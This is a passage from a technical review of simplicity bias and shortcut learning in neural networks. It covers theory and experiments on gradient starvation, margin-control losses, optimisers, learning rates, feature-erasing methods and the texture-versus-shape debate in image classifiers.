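- each step uses a large batch, and the number of examples is at least of the order of d²;
- the loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for any output with the right sign and a size of at least 1;
- the units have no bias terms, the constants that ordinary networks add to each unit's input.

The last two assumptions make it easier for the slab to go unused. The network's outputs end close to +1 and −1, so there is almost no hinge loss left to reduce. A network without bias terms always outputs 0 when its input is 0, so it could not use the slab alone to give a negative score to the class whose slab value is 0.

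In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result, which describes the end of training rather than its first few steps. Their network has bias terms and minimises log-loss. The features can follow many different distributions, provided that they are independent within each class and that exactly one of them separates the classes with a single cut. If the network is infinitely wide and training converges, then under some technical conditions the resulting classifier uses only that feature, however many complex features there are.

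The proof also changes how to interpret the bias. Shah and colleagues describe it as a failure to find the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the distance from the examples to the boundary. Morwani and colleagues fix the size of the weights and define the margin as the network's smallest output in the correct direction on any example. By that definition, the simple classifier has the largest margin, so gradient descent reaches it through its normal tendency to maximize this margin.

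But the simple feature in this theorem is also larger, with a gap between the classes of at least 2, compared with at most 1 along any complex feature. For networks whose weights barely move during training, the proof covers only one dataset, in which the simple feature is at least seven times as large as the others. The theorems therefore do not fully separate simplicity from availability. Shah and colleagues say, however, that their own result holds even when the simple feature has a much narrower gap than the slab.

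### Three directions out of 2,048

Morwani and colleagues also offer a definition of the bias that researchers can apply without first naming the features. A network has it if a small number of directions in its input space meet two conditions:

1. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another example leaves the network's output nearly unchanged.
2. A new network trained only on what lies outside those directions still reaches high accuracy.

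The team tested this on four image datasets, including Waterbirds. They used a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50 to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers. On Waterbirds, the small network's accuracy was 91.9%, and it fell only to 91.5% when the team replaced everything outside three directions in the 2,048-dimensional space with values from a different image. A second network trained without those three directions also did well.

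This shows that the small network left useful information unused, but not that it relied on the simplest visual feature. Any linear classifier depends on only one direction, even if that direction combines thousands of inputs. The three directions here could represent the water, the bird or a mixture of both. The scores also changed by about a quarter when the rest of the input changed, so the network was not strictly invariant to it.

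### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks, which helps only if they make different errors. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles helped when all the features were equally simple. Each network learned different slabs, and averaging ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points from 75%. They then combined a noisy linear feature, which could give at most 75% accuracy, with slabs that allowed perfect accuracy. Every network relied on the linear feature and made the same errors, so an ensemble of ten still scored 75%.

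To make a second network differ from the first, Morwani and colleagues removed the directions that the first one used. On Waterbirds, the two networks did not share 14.5% of their errors, compared with 2.9% for two networks trained independently. Networks can therefore learn other features when their preferred ones are removed.

Adversarial training uses inputs altered slightly to cause errors, so it should favour classifiers that draw on many features. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features. A classifier that used all 20 could withstand alterations of up to 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the ten simpler features. The trained networks combined several of the simpler features to withstand alterations of up to 0.25, and did not respond to the other features. The gaps between the simpler slabs were a third as wide as those between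 the complex ones, so a size advantage like the one in the theorems cannot explain the preference.

When the team trained the networks against alterations of 0.30 or more, which they could have withstood only by using the complex features, accuracy fell to 50%, meaning the networks had failed to learn at all. Adversarial training did not remove the bias in this experiment, partly because training failed where the complex features became necessary.

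### When the simple feature leaves the label open

The simple feature determines all or nearly all of the labels in most of these datasets, but none in the one Du (2023) made for *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*. Its images again combine digits with photographs. The photograph determines whether the correct label is automobile, truck, cat or dog, while the digit only narrows the choice. A 1, for example, appears with automobiles and cats but never with trucks or dogs.

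Du then tested a trained network on every combination of digit and photograph. The network labelled 99.7% of the images containing a 1 as automobiles or cats, whatever the photograph showed. It called 99% of the dogs in that group cats. Its overall accuracy was 49.2%, but it correctly told vehicles from animals 96.8% of the time.

The network used both halves of the image. It used the photograph to tell vehicles from animals, which is easier than telling automobiles from trucks, and in training it used the digit to make the finer distinction. Du calls this pattern hierarchical simplicity bias and compares it to a decision tree that tests the simplest feature first. When the digit alone determined the label, the network's predictions followed the digit 99.2% of the time and made almost no use of the photograph.

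The network may not have learned part of the harder distinction at all. Retraining only the last layer on images without the misleading link raised accuracy to 68.1%, while a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.8%. Du cautions that the data are synthetic and that such a strict order may be hard to observe in practice.

Scimeca and colleagues found a similar range of outcomes when several cues all predicted the label perfectly. On images of plain shapes, every architecture they tested preferred colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while a small ResNet made some use of them. The team then found paths through parameter space along which the training loss stayed close to zero. On a path from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, the networks used colour until near the end, which suggests that solutions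 based on colour are far more common.

They also used photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of the three dominated. Even together, these cues did not seem to account for the networks' perfect accuracy, so the photographs may have contained another, unlabelled cue. The evidence from these more natural images suggests that the networks favoured some features but did not rely on only one.

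### A cue that is nearly good enough

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with real images and no artificial shortcut. The team trained ResNet-50 networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue, using either colour images of stained tissue or infrared images of the same sections. The infrared images have ten channels, which record the tissue's chemistry at each pixel. Accuracy on new patients was 83.9% with the stained images and 76.4% with the infrared ones.

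The infrared images contained the necessary information. When the researchers used another network to translate them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on those images reached 83.2%. But the infrared classifiers barely used the spatial structure of the tissue. The researchers averaged each image down to a single value per channel, which removed all spatial detail, and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5 points for the infrared images, compared with more than 20 points for the stained ones.

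Oh and colleagues suggest that a network can use the average chemistry to fit most of the training set, with an accuracy of 82.6%, so there is little pressure to learn structure. To test this, they trained networks on one infrared channel at a time. The more useful a channel's average value was for the diagnosis, the less its network depended on fine detail. This supports the explanation, though the correlation is across only ten channels.

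The networks relied strongly, but not exclusively, on the simple cue. Their training accuracy was about five points higher with full images than with averaged ones, so they did learn something from the spatial detail, but it did not help with new patients. Du's network, by contrast, learned useful features from the photographs because it could not determine any label without them. When a simple cue determines most labels, too few difficult examples may remain for a network to learn a complex feature that generalises. Without help from the stained images, existing methods for reducing such biases raised accuracy by at most four points and did not solve the problem.

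### Parity tasks

Parity tasks let researchers set precisely how complex and how predictive a feature is. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset is odd or even. Longer strings make the subset harder to find. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used such features to compare a transformer with a multilayer perceptron, a plain fully connected network.

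The data contained two parity features. One had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and the other ranged from 6 to 12 bits and from useless to perfectly predictive. With at least 80,000 examples, both networks learned to use the more predictive feature. The simpler feature kept its advantage in Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset, but not here.

The outcome was different with five short features of predictivity 0.6 and one perfect feature. Both networks could learn a 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature, but they generally failed to use a perfect feature of 10 bits or more when the five weak features were present. The weak features may have interfered with learning the perfect one, although they also made the input longer. With unlimited new examples, the perceptron improved but the transformer often did worse.

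Paren attributes the transformer's difficulty to a stronger simplicity bias. The comparison is confounded, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Some of its failures also came from not fitting the training data in the time allowed, rather than from relying on the wrong feature.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) isolate the choice better in *Trapped by simplicity*. They flipped some input bits at random during training, then tested whether networks had learned the rule that applied to the original bits. Transformers failed to learn most randomly chosen rules. Simplicity bias is only one possible explanation, because random flips often make a simpler rule more accurate on the training data than the original rule.

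The researchers therefore constructed a case in which the true rule and a simpler one were about equally accurate on the altered data. They measured simplicity by sensitivity, the average number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer. Transformers learned the simpler, less sensitive rule. Adding a loss term that rewarded sensitivity allowed them to learn the true rule, but only within a narrow range of strengths for that term. This is direct evidence that a preference for simplicity can determine which rule a transformer learns when two rules fit the data about equally well.

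### Why the same bias helps networks generalise

The bias is also a leading explanation of why large networks perform well on new examples. They have enough parameters to fit even randomly assigned labels, so fitting the training set does not by itself explain this success. Many functions fit any given training set, and most of them give arbitrary answers on other inputs. A preference for simple functions would favour those that extend the pattern in the training data to new inputs.

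The theory with which Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour makes this precise. For randomly chosen parameters, the probability of getting a particular function f is at most about

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f, with a greater than zero. Each additional 1/a bits of complexity halves the limit. The theory describes random parameters rather than trained ones. It explains the behaviour of trained networks only if gradient descent tends to find the kinds of function that are common among random parameters.

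The 16-bit parity task shows how much such a preference can help. Paren's networks trained on at most 8,000 of the 65,536 possible strings, and any labelling of the other 57,000 or more would have been consistent with the training data. Both networks still learned the correct rule and classified every test string correctly. A learner that favours parity rules needs very little data to find the right one, because there are only 12,870 ways to choose the 8 bits that matter.

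Peters and colleagues found a similar benefit with noisy inputs. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design with a weaker bias towards simple functions. When the task was to find the majority value among 5 relevant bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. In the case designed to make the transformers fail, the LSTMs did not learn the true rule either. They overfitted and did no better than if they had memorised the training data.

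Scimeca and colleagues argue that whether simplicity bias helps or harms depends on the test conditions. A simple rule that fits the training data usually works on test data from the same distribution, but may fail when the link between the cue and the label changes. This is mostly right, though the bias can also reduce accuracy on data from the same distribution, as it did with the noisy linear feature and the infrared images.

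The benefit can also extend to changed conditions. In work by Marty and colleagues, small networks relied on a digit's shape until they had enough data to memorise less reliable patterns. Under their theory, more varied training data should let a network abandon a simpler shortcut after fewer examples, because the variety increases the core feature's predictive advantage over the shortcut.

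## How learning one feature stops the learning of another

Gradient starvation is a proposed explanation for why a network that has learned one predictive feature learns little about the next. A network changes its parameters only in response to its errors, so once one feature gives the right answers, the network has few errors left to learn from. This mechanism underlies the third step of the argument from simplicity. If this explanation is right, a method that preserves the errors or blocks the first feature should allow the network to learn the second.

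### Frequent and rare features

The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a class with two features that never occur in the other class. Every example of the class has the first feature, but only a fraction λ also has the second. Suppose that training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the network then sees the second feature alone, it gives the correct class a probability of at most

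1 / (1 + exp(−λ·log((1 − δ)/δ))).

If a tenth of the examples have the second feature and training continues to a confidence of 99.99%, this limit is 72%. If only one example in a hundred has it, the limit is 52%, even though the feature identifies the class with certainty. The network can learn the second feature only from examples that also contain the first, and learning the first has already removed most of the error on those examples.

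The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate different hidden units from the start. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening every dog and darkening every cat. It classified all the test images altered in the same way correctly, but scored only 43.2% on the unaltered ones. They conclude that the most frequent feature had starved the others. But brightness also affects every pixel, and a single brightness threshold separates the classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether frequency, availability or simplicity was responsible.

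### Two features that always agree

A linear model with two inputs is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the inputs be 4y and y, where y is the label, +1 or −1. Both always give the right label, but the first is four times as strong. With weights w₁ and w₂, the model's output, also called the logit, is

f = 4y·w₁ + y·w₂.

The margin of an example is y·f, the label times the logit, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Here the margin is m = 4w₁ + w₂ for every example. Under log-loss, the error signal is the probability the model gives the wrong label, e = 1/(1 + exp(m)). Gradient descent increases w₁ at a rate of 4e and w₂ at a rate of e.

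Both weights start at zero, where the error signal is 0.5. Since w₁ grows four times as fast and multiplies an input four times as large, the two features always contribute to the logit in a ratio of 16 to 1. When the logit reaches 5, the error signal has fallen to 0.0067 and both weights are learning at about a seventy-fifth of their original speed. Suppose that training stops there:

| Test input | Strong feature | Weak feature | Margin | Probability of right label |
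|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features as in training | 4.71 | 0.29 | 5.00 | 99.3% |
| Strong feature removed | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 57.3% |
| Strong feature reversed | −4.71 | 0.29 | −4.41 | 1.2% |

The model still gives the right answer without the strong feature, but so weakly that a little noise could change it. It is wrong every time when the strong feature is reversed.

The 16-to-1 ratio comes from the strengths of the features and would be the same at any point in training. Starvation explains why the weak feature's contribution stays so small in absolute terms. If each feature were learned alone for the same training time, with small steps, the weak one would contribute 2.07 and the strong one 4.94. Learning them together reduces the strong feature's contribution by about 5% and the weak feature's by 86%. Training longer is not a practical remedy, because the weak feature would contribute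 5 only once the logit reached 85, which would take more than 10³⁴ times as long.

### Features that sometimes disagree

The outcome changes if the strong feature is right only 90% of the time and the weak one is always right. The strong feature's contribution stops growing at about 2.2, where the pull from the examples it gets wrong balances the pull from those it gets right. The average error signal is still 0.18 at that point, about 27 times as large as in the first example, and all of it increases the weak feature's weight because that feature is right on every example.

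As the weak feature's contribution grows, the strong feature's shrinks. The two are equal at about 1.42, and beyond that point the model classifies the exceptions correctly. Reaching that point takes roughly as much training as the first example needed to reach a logit of 5. Eventually the strong feature's contribution settles near 1.1 while the weak feature's continues to grow.

This recovery depends on the model having no other way to fit the exceptions. In the linear experiment of Puli and colleagues, the model fit them using noise instead. They show why this is easy with many noisy inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each exception's noise by its label and uses the sum as its weights. With d noisy inputs, this raises the margins of the exceptions in proportion to d, but disturbs the other margins only in proportion to √d. A photograph also has many more inputs than a dataset like Waterbirds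 has exceptions, so a network can presumably fit them in a similar way.

### From linear models to wide networks

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the idea into a theory of deep networks. They assume that the network is so wide that its parameters barely move during training, which makes its output a linear function of those parameters. They split the training data into features, each with a strength, and measure the trained network's response to each feature. One feature starves another if increasing the first feature's strength reduces the trained network's response to the second.

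In the worked example, the weak feature contributes 2.5 to a logit of 5 if the two features are equally strong, 1.0 if the other is twice as strong, and 0.29 if it is four times as strong. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features starves the weaker under log-loss with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Their proof covers features that overlap slightly across the training examples, but not features that always agree, because their definition would count those as one feature.

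One experiment illustrates the effect with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were slightly further apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only one coordinate. Training for longer, using weight decay or other common regularisers, or changing the optimiser or architecture did not bring back the curved boundary.

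Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the output itself:

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))) + (λ/2)·f(x)².

In the theory, the penalty cancels the terms that make learning one feature depend on learning another. With the penalty, the network learned a curved boundary for the separated crescents. On CIFAR-10, the penalty left accuracy on unaltered images at about 93% and raised accuracy on images altered to cause errors from 30.1% to 67.7%.

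The team then tested spectral decoupling on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was at least 5, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label about 85% of the time in training and only 10% of the time in testing. A network with standard training scored 23.7% on the test set, and one with spectral decoupling scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network with spectral decoupling had still learned colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only colour, with its link to the labels still reversed, both networks scored 9.4%. But the one with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

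This shows that a penalty on the output can change which feature the network relies on, but the network did not find the right feature unaided. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so the best classifier for the training data would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. The researchers chose the training settings using the reversed test data, and they describe the result as a probe of how much control the method gives.

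Spectral decoupling does not change the split between features in the worked example where they always agree. Its penalty changes both weights in the same 4-to-1 proportion as the loss does, so the contributions stay at 16 to 1. It does reduce reliance on the strong feature when that feature is wrong for a tenth of the examples. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at the same margin for every example, and the model can give every example that margin only if the strong feature contributes nothing.

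### Large margins and equal margins

Puli and colleagues base a competing explanation on such equal margins. Log-loss keeps falling as margins grow, so training favours large margins, and a model can reach these with smaller weights by combining a large shortcut with noise than by using a small reliable feature. They also point out that spectral decoupling works in their linear experiment even though the data violate an assumption of the gradient starvation theory.

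They prove that equal margins would solve the problem in this experiment. If there are more examples than inputs, a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example must rely only on the feature that is always right. To encourage equal margins, they use four losses, which they call margin control. Each loss rises again once an example's margin passes a certain size:

- **Spectral decoupling** adds λ·f² to the log-loss.
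- **The logarithmic penalty** adds λ·log(1 + f²), which grows more slowly.
- **Damping** multiplies the margin m by 1/(1 + exp(m/T)) before calculating the log-loss. The product rises until m is about 1.28T and then falls.
- **Stitching** uses the ordinary log-loss up to a margin u, and replaces any larger margin m with 2u − m.

They tested the losses on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The CelebA task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over two runs. In the columns marked "groups known", the researchers used validation images labelled by group to choose training settings. In the other columns, they had only the ordinary labels.

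| Loss | Waterbirds, groups known | Waterbirds, groups unknown | CelebA, groups known | CelebA, groups unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard log-loss | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 |
| Damping | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 |
| Stitching | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 |

Every loss improved on standard training in all four comparisons, which is good evidence that limiting margins helps. But the size of the benefit depends on how well researchers tune the baseline. Pezeshki and colleagues reported that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40% to 83%. When Puli and colleagues also tuned standard training with group labels, the improvement was about nine points instead of 43. Pezeshki and colleagues also used a variant of the penalty with four settings to tune, and their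 average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### The network's kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that limiting margins may not be enough. They study the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that the network learns independently. Under squared error, the remaining error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ decays as exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. The network therefore learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first.

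For linear networks, they show that large clusters of similar examples, such as waterbirds on water, tend to produce these large eigenvalues. Clusters also affect the final classifier. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other, all at distance 1 from the origin, and each cluster has the same variance σ² in every direction. A cluster that makes up a share π of the data then receives a weight of size

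π / (σ² + π).

If the clusters have no spread, every cluster gets a weight of 1, however small it is. Suppose instead that σ² is 0.1 and that, roughly as in Waterbirds, two large clusters have 47.5% of the data each and two exceptional ones have 2.5% each. The large clusters get a weight of 0.83 and the exceptional ones 0.20. The classifier would then misclassify about 1.5% of new examples from the large clusters and 30% of those from the exceptional ones. With equal weights, it would misclassify about 6% of new examples from both kinds of cluster. The unequal weights give fewer errors overall, so the classifier's reliance on the majority doesn't mean that training failed to find a better classifier for the same data.

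Lim and colleagues prove that spectral decoupling does not always solve the problem. A very strong penalty keeps every output close to zero, where log-loss is almost a straight line. Adding the penalty λf²/2 to a straight line gives a squared error with smaller targets, so the classifier has the same boundary as one trained on squared error, and that boundary still favours the large clusters. This does not contradict the result about equal margins, because the reliable feature in the linear data of Puli and colleagues contains no noise. A classifier can therefore give every example in that data exactly the same margin, which is generally impossible in the noisy clusters.

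The evidence from real networks is weaker. In a pretrained ResNet-18, labels based on the shortcut aligned better with the kernel's largest eigenvalues than the true labels did, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But the researchers chose these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on test images, which makes the match less surprising. They also acknowledge that the eigenvalues may not predict the final weights. Moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can reduce its weight in the final classifier.

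### Adam and gradient descent

The two competing explanations above concern the loss and the data, but the optimiser also affects how much weight each feature receives. Adam, a widely used alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. Without averaging over time, Adam becomes sign descent, which changes every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient.

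In the worked example with features that always agree, sign descent increases w₁ and w₂ equally, so the features' contributions to the logit have a ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. At a logit of 5, they are 4 and 1. Without the strong feature, the model gives the right label a probability of 73% instead of 57%, but it is still wrong when the strong feature is reversed. The error signal also falls to 0.0067 as before, so sign descent divides the logit more evenly between the features but does not prevent starvation.

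*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for networks with one hidden layer. In their data, one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Gradient descent with very small steps aligned every hidden unit with the horizontal direction, which gave a straight boundary, while sign descent used both directions and gave a bent one. Under some conditions, the bent boundary is also more accurate on ordinary test data.

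The proof uses the loss −y·f, whose gradient does not shrink as the margin grows, yet gradient descent still ends up using only the simpler feature. Gradient starvation depends on a shrinking gradient, so it cannot be the only cause of simplicity bias.

Vasudeva and colleagues found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than stochastic gradient descent on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. But Adam is not a reliable remedy. It did not restore the curved boundary between the two crescents, and Shah and colleagues found that changing the optimiser did not help in their slab experiments. They had rotated the inputs at random, which might matter because sign descent depends on how the data line up with the individual input coordinates.

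### Learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, varied it across many datasets and architectures. Between 2.5% and 10% of the training images were exceptions in most of their composite image datasets, and the shortcut was useless at test time. Higher rates generally made networks rely more on the core feature. The lowest and highest accuracies that Barsbey and colleagues report over the range of learning rates show how much this can matter:

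| Dataset | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Two digits, one brighter | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Digits joined to photographs | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

With a vision transformer on CelebA, the difference in worst-group accuracy was smaller, from 40.9% to 48.2%. Their explanation is that large steps make the network very confident in its wrong answers to the exceptions. If a network that relies on a shortcut has a margin of 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on exceptions, and exceptions are 2.5% of the data, they account for 10% of the total loss. If all the outputs become five times larger, the exceptions account for 95% of the loss, so training mostly pushes the network to stop using the shortcut.

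Puli and colleagues had offered another explanation, that large learning rates and strong weight decay keep margins small and similar. On CelebA, their best standard network had nearly equal losses on images that matched the shortcut and images that did not. But on the coloured digits and the paired digits, Barsbey and colleagues found that the two groups' losses were closer together at low learning rates than at high ones, so equal margins do not explain the benefit in general.

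The explanation based on confident mistakes applies only when the training data contains exceptions. If two features always agree, as in the first worked example, a larger learning rate does not change the ratio of their contributions. The learning rate also matters when judging other methods, because a new loss can look better than it is if standard training used a poor rate.

### Learned activation functions

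An activation function, such as the ReLU, is the operation a unit applies to its input. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that simplicity bias depends mainly on the activation function and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. They tested this by learning new activation functions.

The method represents an activation function as a chain of straight segments, typically joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network with the function held fixed. An outer loop then adjusts the points to reduce the network's loss on validation data. The procedure repeats with new starting weights and new samples of data so that the function does not become specialised to one network.

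The team used a ten-class version of the images that join digits to photographs. As in the two-class version, a ReLU network relied only on the digits. They then learned two activation functions, one with validation images in which only the photograph was informative and the other with images in which only the digit was. Each function made networks rely more on the feature that was informative in its validation images. The training images and the use of gradient descent stayed the same, which supports the claim that architecture affects which feature a network relies on.

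With enough training, the networks returned to relying mainly on the simple features, so the researchers had to stop training early. Even then, the networks were less accurate on the photographs than a network trained with uninformative digits. A suitable activation function can therefore make a complex feature easier to learn, but it doesn't remove the simple feature's advantage later in training. The validation images also provided information about which half mattered, which isn't available in standard training.

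### Erasing what an early layer has learned

If one feature starves another, removing the first should let the network learn the second. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, built a method called SIFER on this idea. It assumes that simple features appear in early layers, and attaches a small auxiliary network to one of them. Training then alternates between two steps:

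1. The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the early layer's output, without changing the main network. Meanwhile, the main network trains as usual.
2. The auxiliary network is frozen, and the layers below it change so that it gives every class the same probability. With n classes, the loss for this step is the cross-entropy between the auxiliary network's answer and a probability of 1/n for each class.

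The second step removes whatever the auxiliary network could use. The researchers use validation data to choose where to attach the auxiliary network, how many layers it has, and how often and how strongly to erase.

In one test, the colour of each image of a 0 or 1 always indicated its label. When the researchers chose the settings using randomly coloured validation images, SIFER reached 99.5% accuracy on images where colour did not indicate the label, compared with 57.0% for standard training. The starvation account predicts this result.

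The result was much weaker for digits joined to photographs of cars and trucks. SIFER stopped the network from relying on the digit, since accuracy was about 49% when only the digit was informative. But when only the photograph was informative, accuracy rose only from 58.1% with standard training to 62.4% with SIFER. This is far below what a network trained on the photographs alone can reach, so suppressing the simple feature was not enough for the network to learn the complex one well. The erasing steps may have damaged features that were also needed to classify the photograph, or the auxiliary network may have erased some of the photograph's information along with the digit's.

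SIFER did better on ordinary photographs. BAR is a set of images of six human activities, such as climbing, with typical backgrounds in all the training images and unusual ones in all the test images. SIFER scored 65.8% and standard training 35.3% when the validation data had no unusual backgrounds either. This case is important because methods that rely on errors caused by exceptions would have little to work with when there are no exceptions. However, pretraining may explain part of the result, because SIFER started from a pretrained network, and standard training from a network pretrained without labels had reached 60.9% in earlier work.

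### When the simple feature is the right one

These methods don't identify the object, so they can't be used to determine whether a simple feature is a shortcut. Margin control favours the feature that always gives the right training label, which may be the simple one. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also help a network generalise by keeping it from learning weaker features that would only fit the noise.

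For ordinary image classification, weakening the simplicity bias may bring little benefit. When Teney and colleagues learned activation functions for four standard image datasets, accuracy barely improved. Starting from a ReLU, the procedure arrived at a smooth curve much like the GELU, which is already widely used. But learned functions clearly improved accuracy when the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity, which requires sharper changes in output.

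Tiwari and Shenoy tested this directly by making colour the correct feature in their coloured digits. They chose SIFER's settings using validation images in which the digit's shape was random. The resulting network scored 99.6% using colour and close to chance when only shape was informative. The training images were the same as when a network trained with SIFER had learned to use shape, so the validation images determined which feature the network kept.

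## Texture and shape

A shortcut can be part of the object itself. Fur helps to predict the label "cat", so a network could learn to recognise fur and make little use of the rest of the animal. From about 2018, many researchers accepted that convolutional networks rely on texture in this way, and a natural explanation was that texture is easier to learn than shape. Experiments in 2020 cast doubt on that explanation, and work from 2025 and 2026 disputes the measurements of that reliance.

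### Texture, local shape and global shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a patch of elephant skin. By this definition, a picture packed with bottles is a texture, although a single bottle is an object. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette.

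Later work distinguishes global shape, the overall form of an object including its outline, from local shape, the form of its parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which are both rectangular but have different local shapes.

The boundary between local shape and texture is less clear. A cat's eye has its own shape, but a network could also detect it as a small patch of detail anywhere in the image. Researchers who disagree about texture bias sometimes classify such details differently.

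### Cue-conflict images

To test whether networks rely on shape or texture, Geirhos and colleagues made images in which the two conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, car and elephant. They then combined pairs of pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until its layout matches one picture and its surface patterns match another. For example, an image might have the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

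The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Ten people also classified the images. They saw each one for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, under instructions that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted the answers that matched each cue and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

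People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50 had one of 22.1%. The other three networks, all convolutional, scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The networks also did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. This is weaker evidence, because networks often fail on any kind of image they have not seen in training. Cue-conflict images were meant to avoid this problem by looking more like photographs.

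Texture could account for much of a network's success on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that cannot relate distant parts of an image to each other. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel patches ranked the correct label in its top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" They describe reliance on texture as a possible shortcut and a version of Occam's razor.

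### Stylized-ImageNet

If texture is enough to classify ImageNet images, making it uninformative should force a network to learn shape. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. The result, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most of each object's form but gives it a texture unrelated to its class. The BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached only 10.0% top-five accuracy on it, so small patches were no longer enough to classify the images.

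A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design was unchanged, so the researchers concluded that texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Later papers often misreport this as a claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture.

The network trained only on stylised images was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, classifying 60.2% correctly, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Training on both datasets and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs raised accuracy to 76.7%. Training on both also made the network more accurate on images with noise, blur, fog and other damage.

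Greater use of shape may not be the reason for these benefits. In a test of locating objects, the network trained on both datasets and then fine-tuned on photographs raised the score from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on stylised images scored 70.6, despite its shape bias of 81%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that training on stylised images can make a network more robust without shape bias contributing.

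### Random crops and other causes of the bias

Networks might favour texture because it is easier to learn, or because ImageNet training makes it more useful. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tried to separate these explanations in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They trained new networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, using either shape or texture as the correct label, and compared how quickly the networks learned each task.

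Their clearest test used Navon figures, in which many copies of a small letter form one large letter. An H made of small S's has the shape H and the texture S. One task was to identify the large letter, and the other was to identify the small one. Both tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale, so neither is harder in principle. ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network, both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. AlexNet also needed less training time and fewer examples to learn the large letter than the small one.

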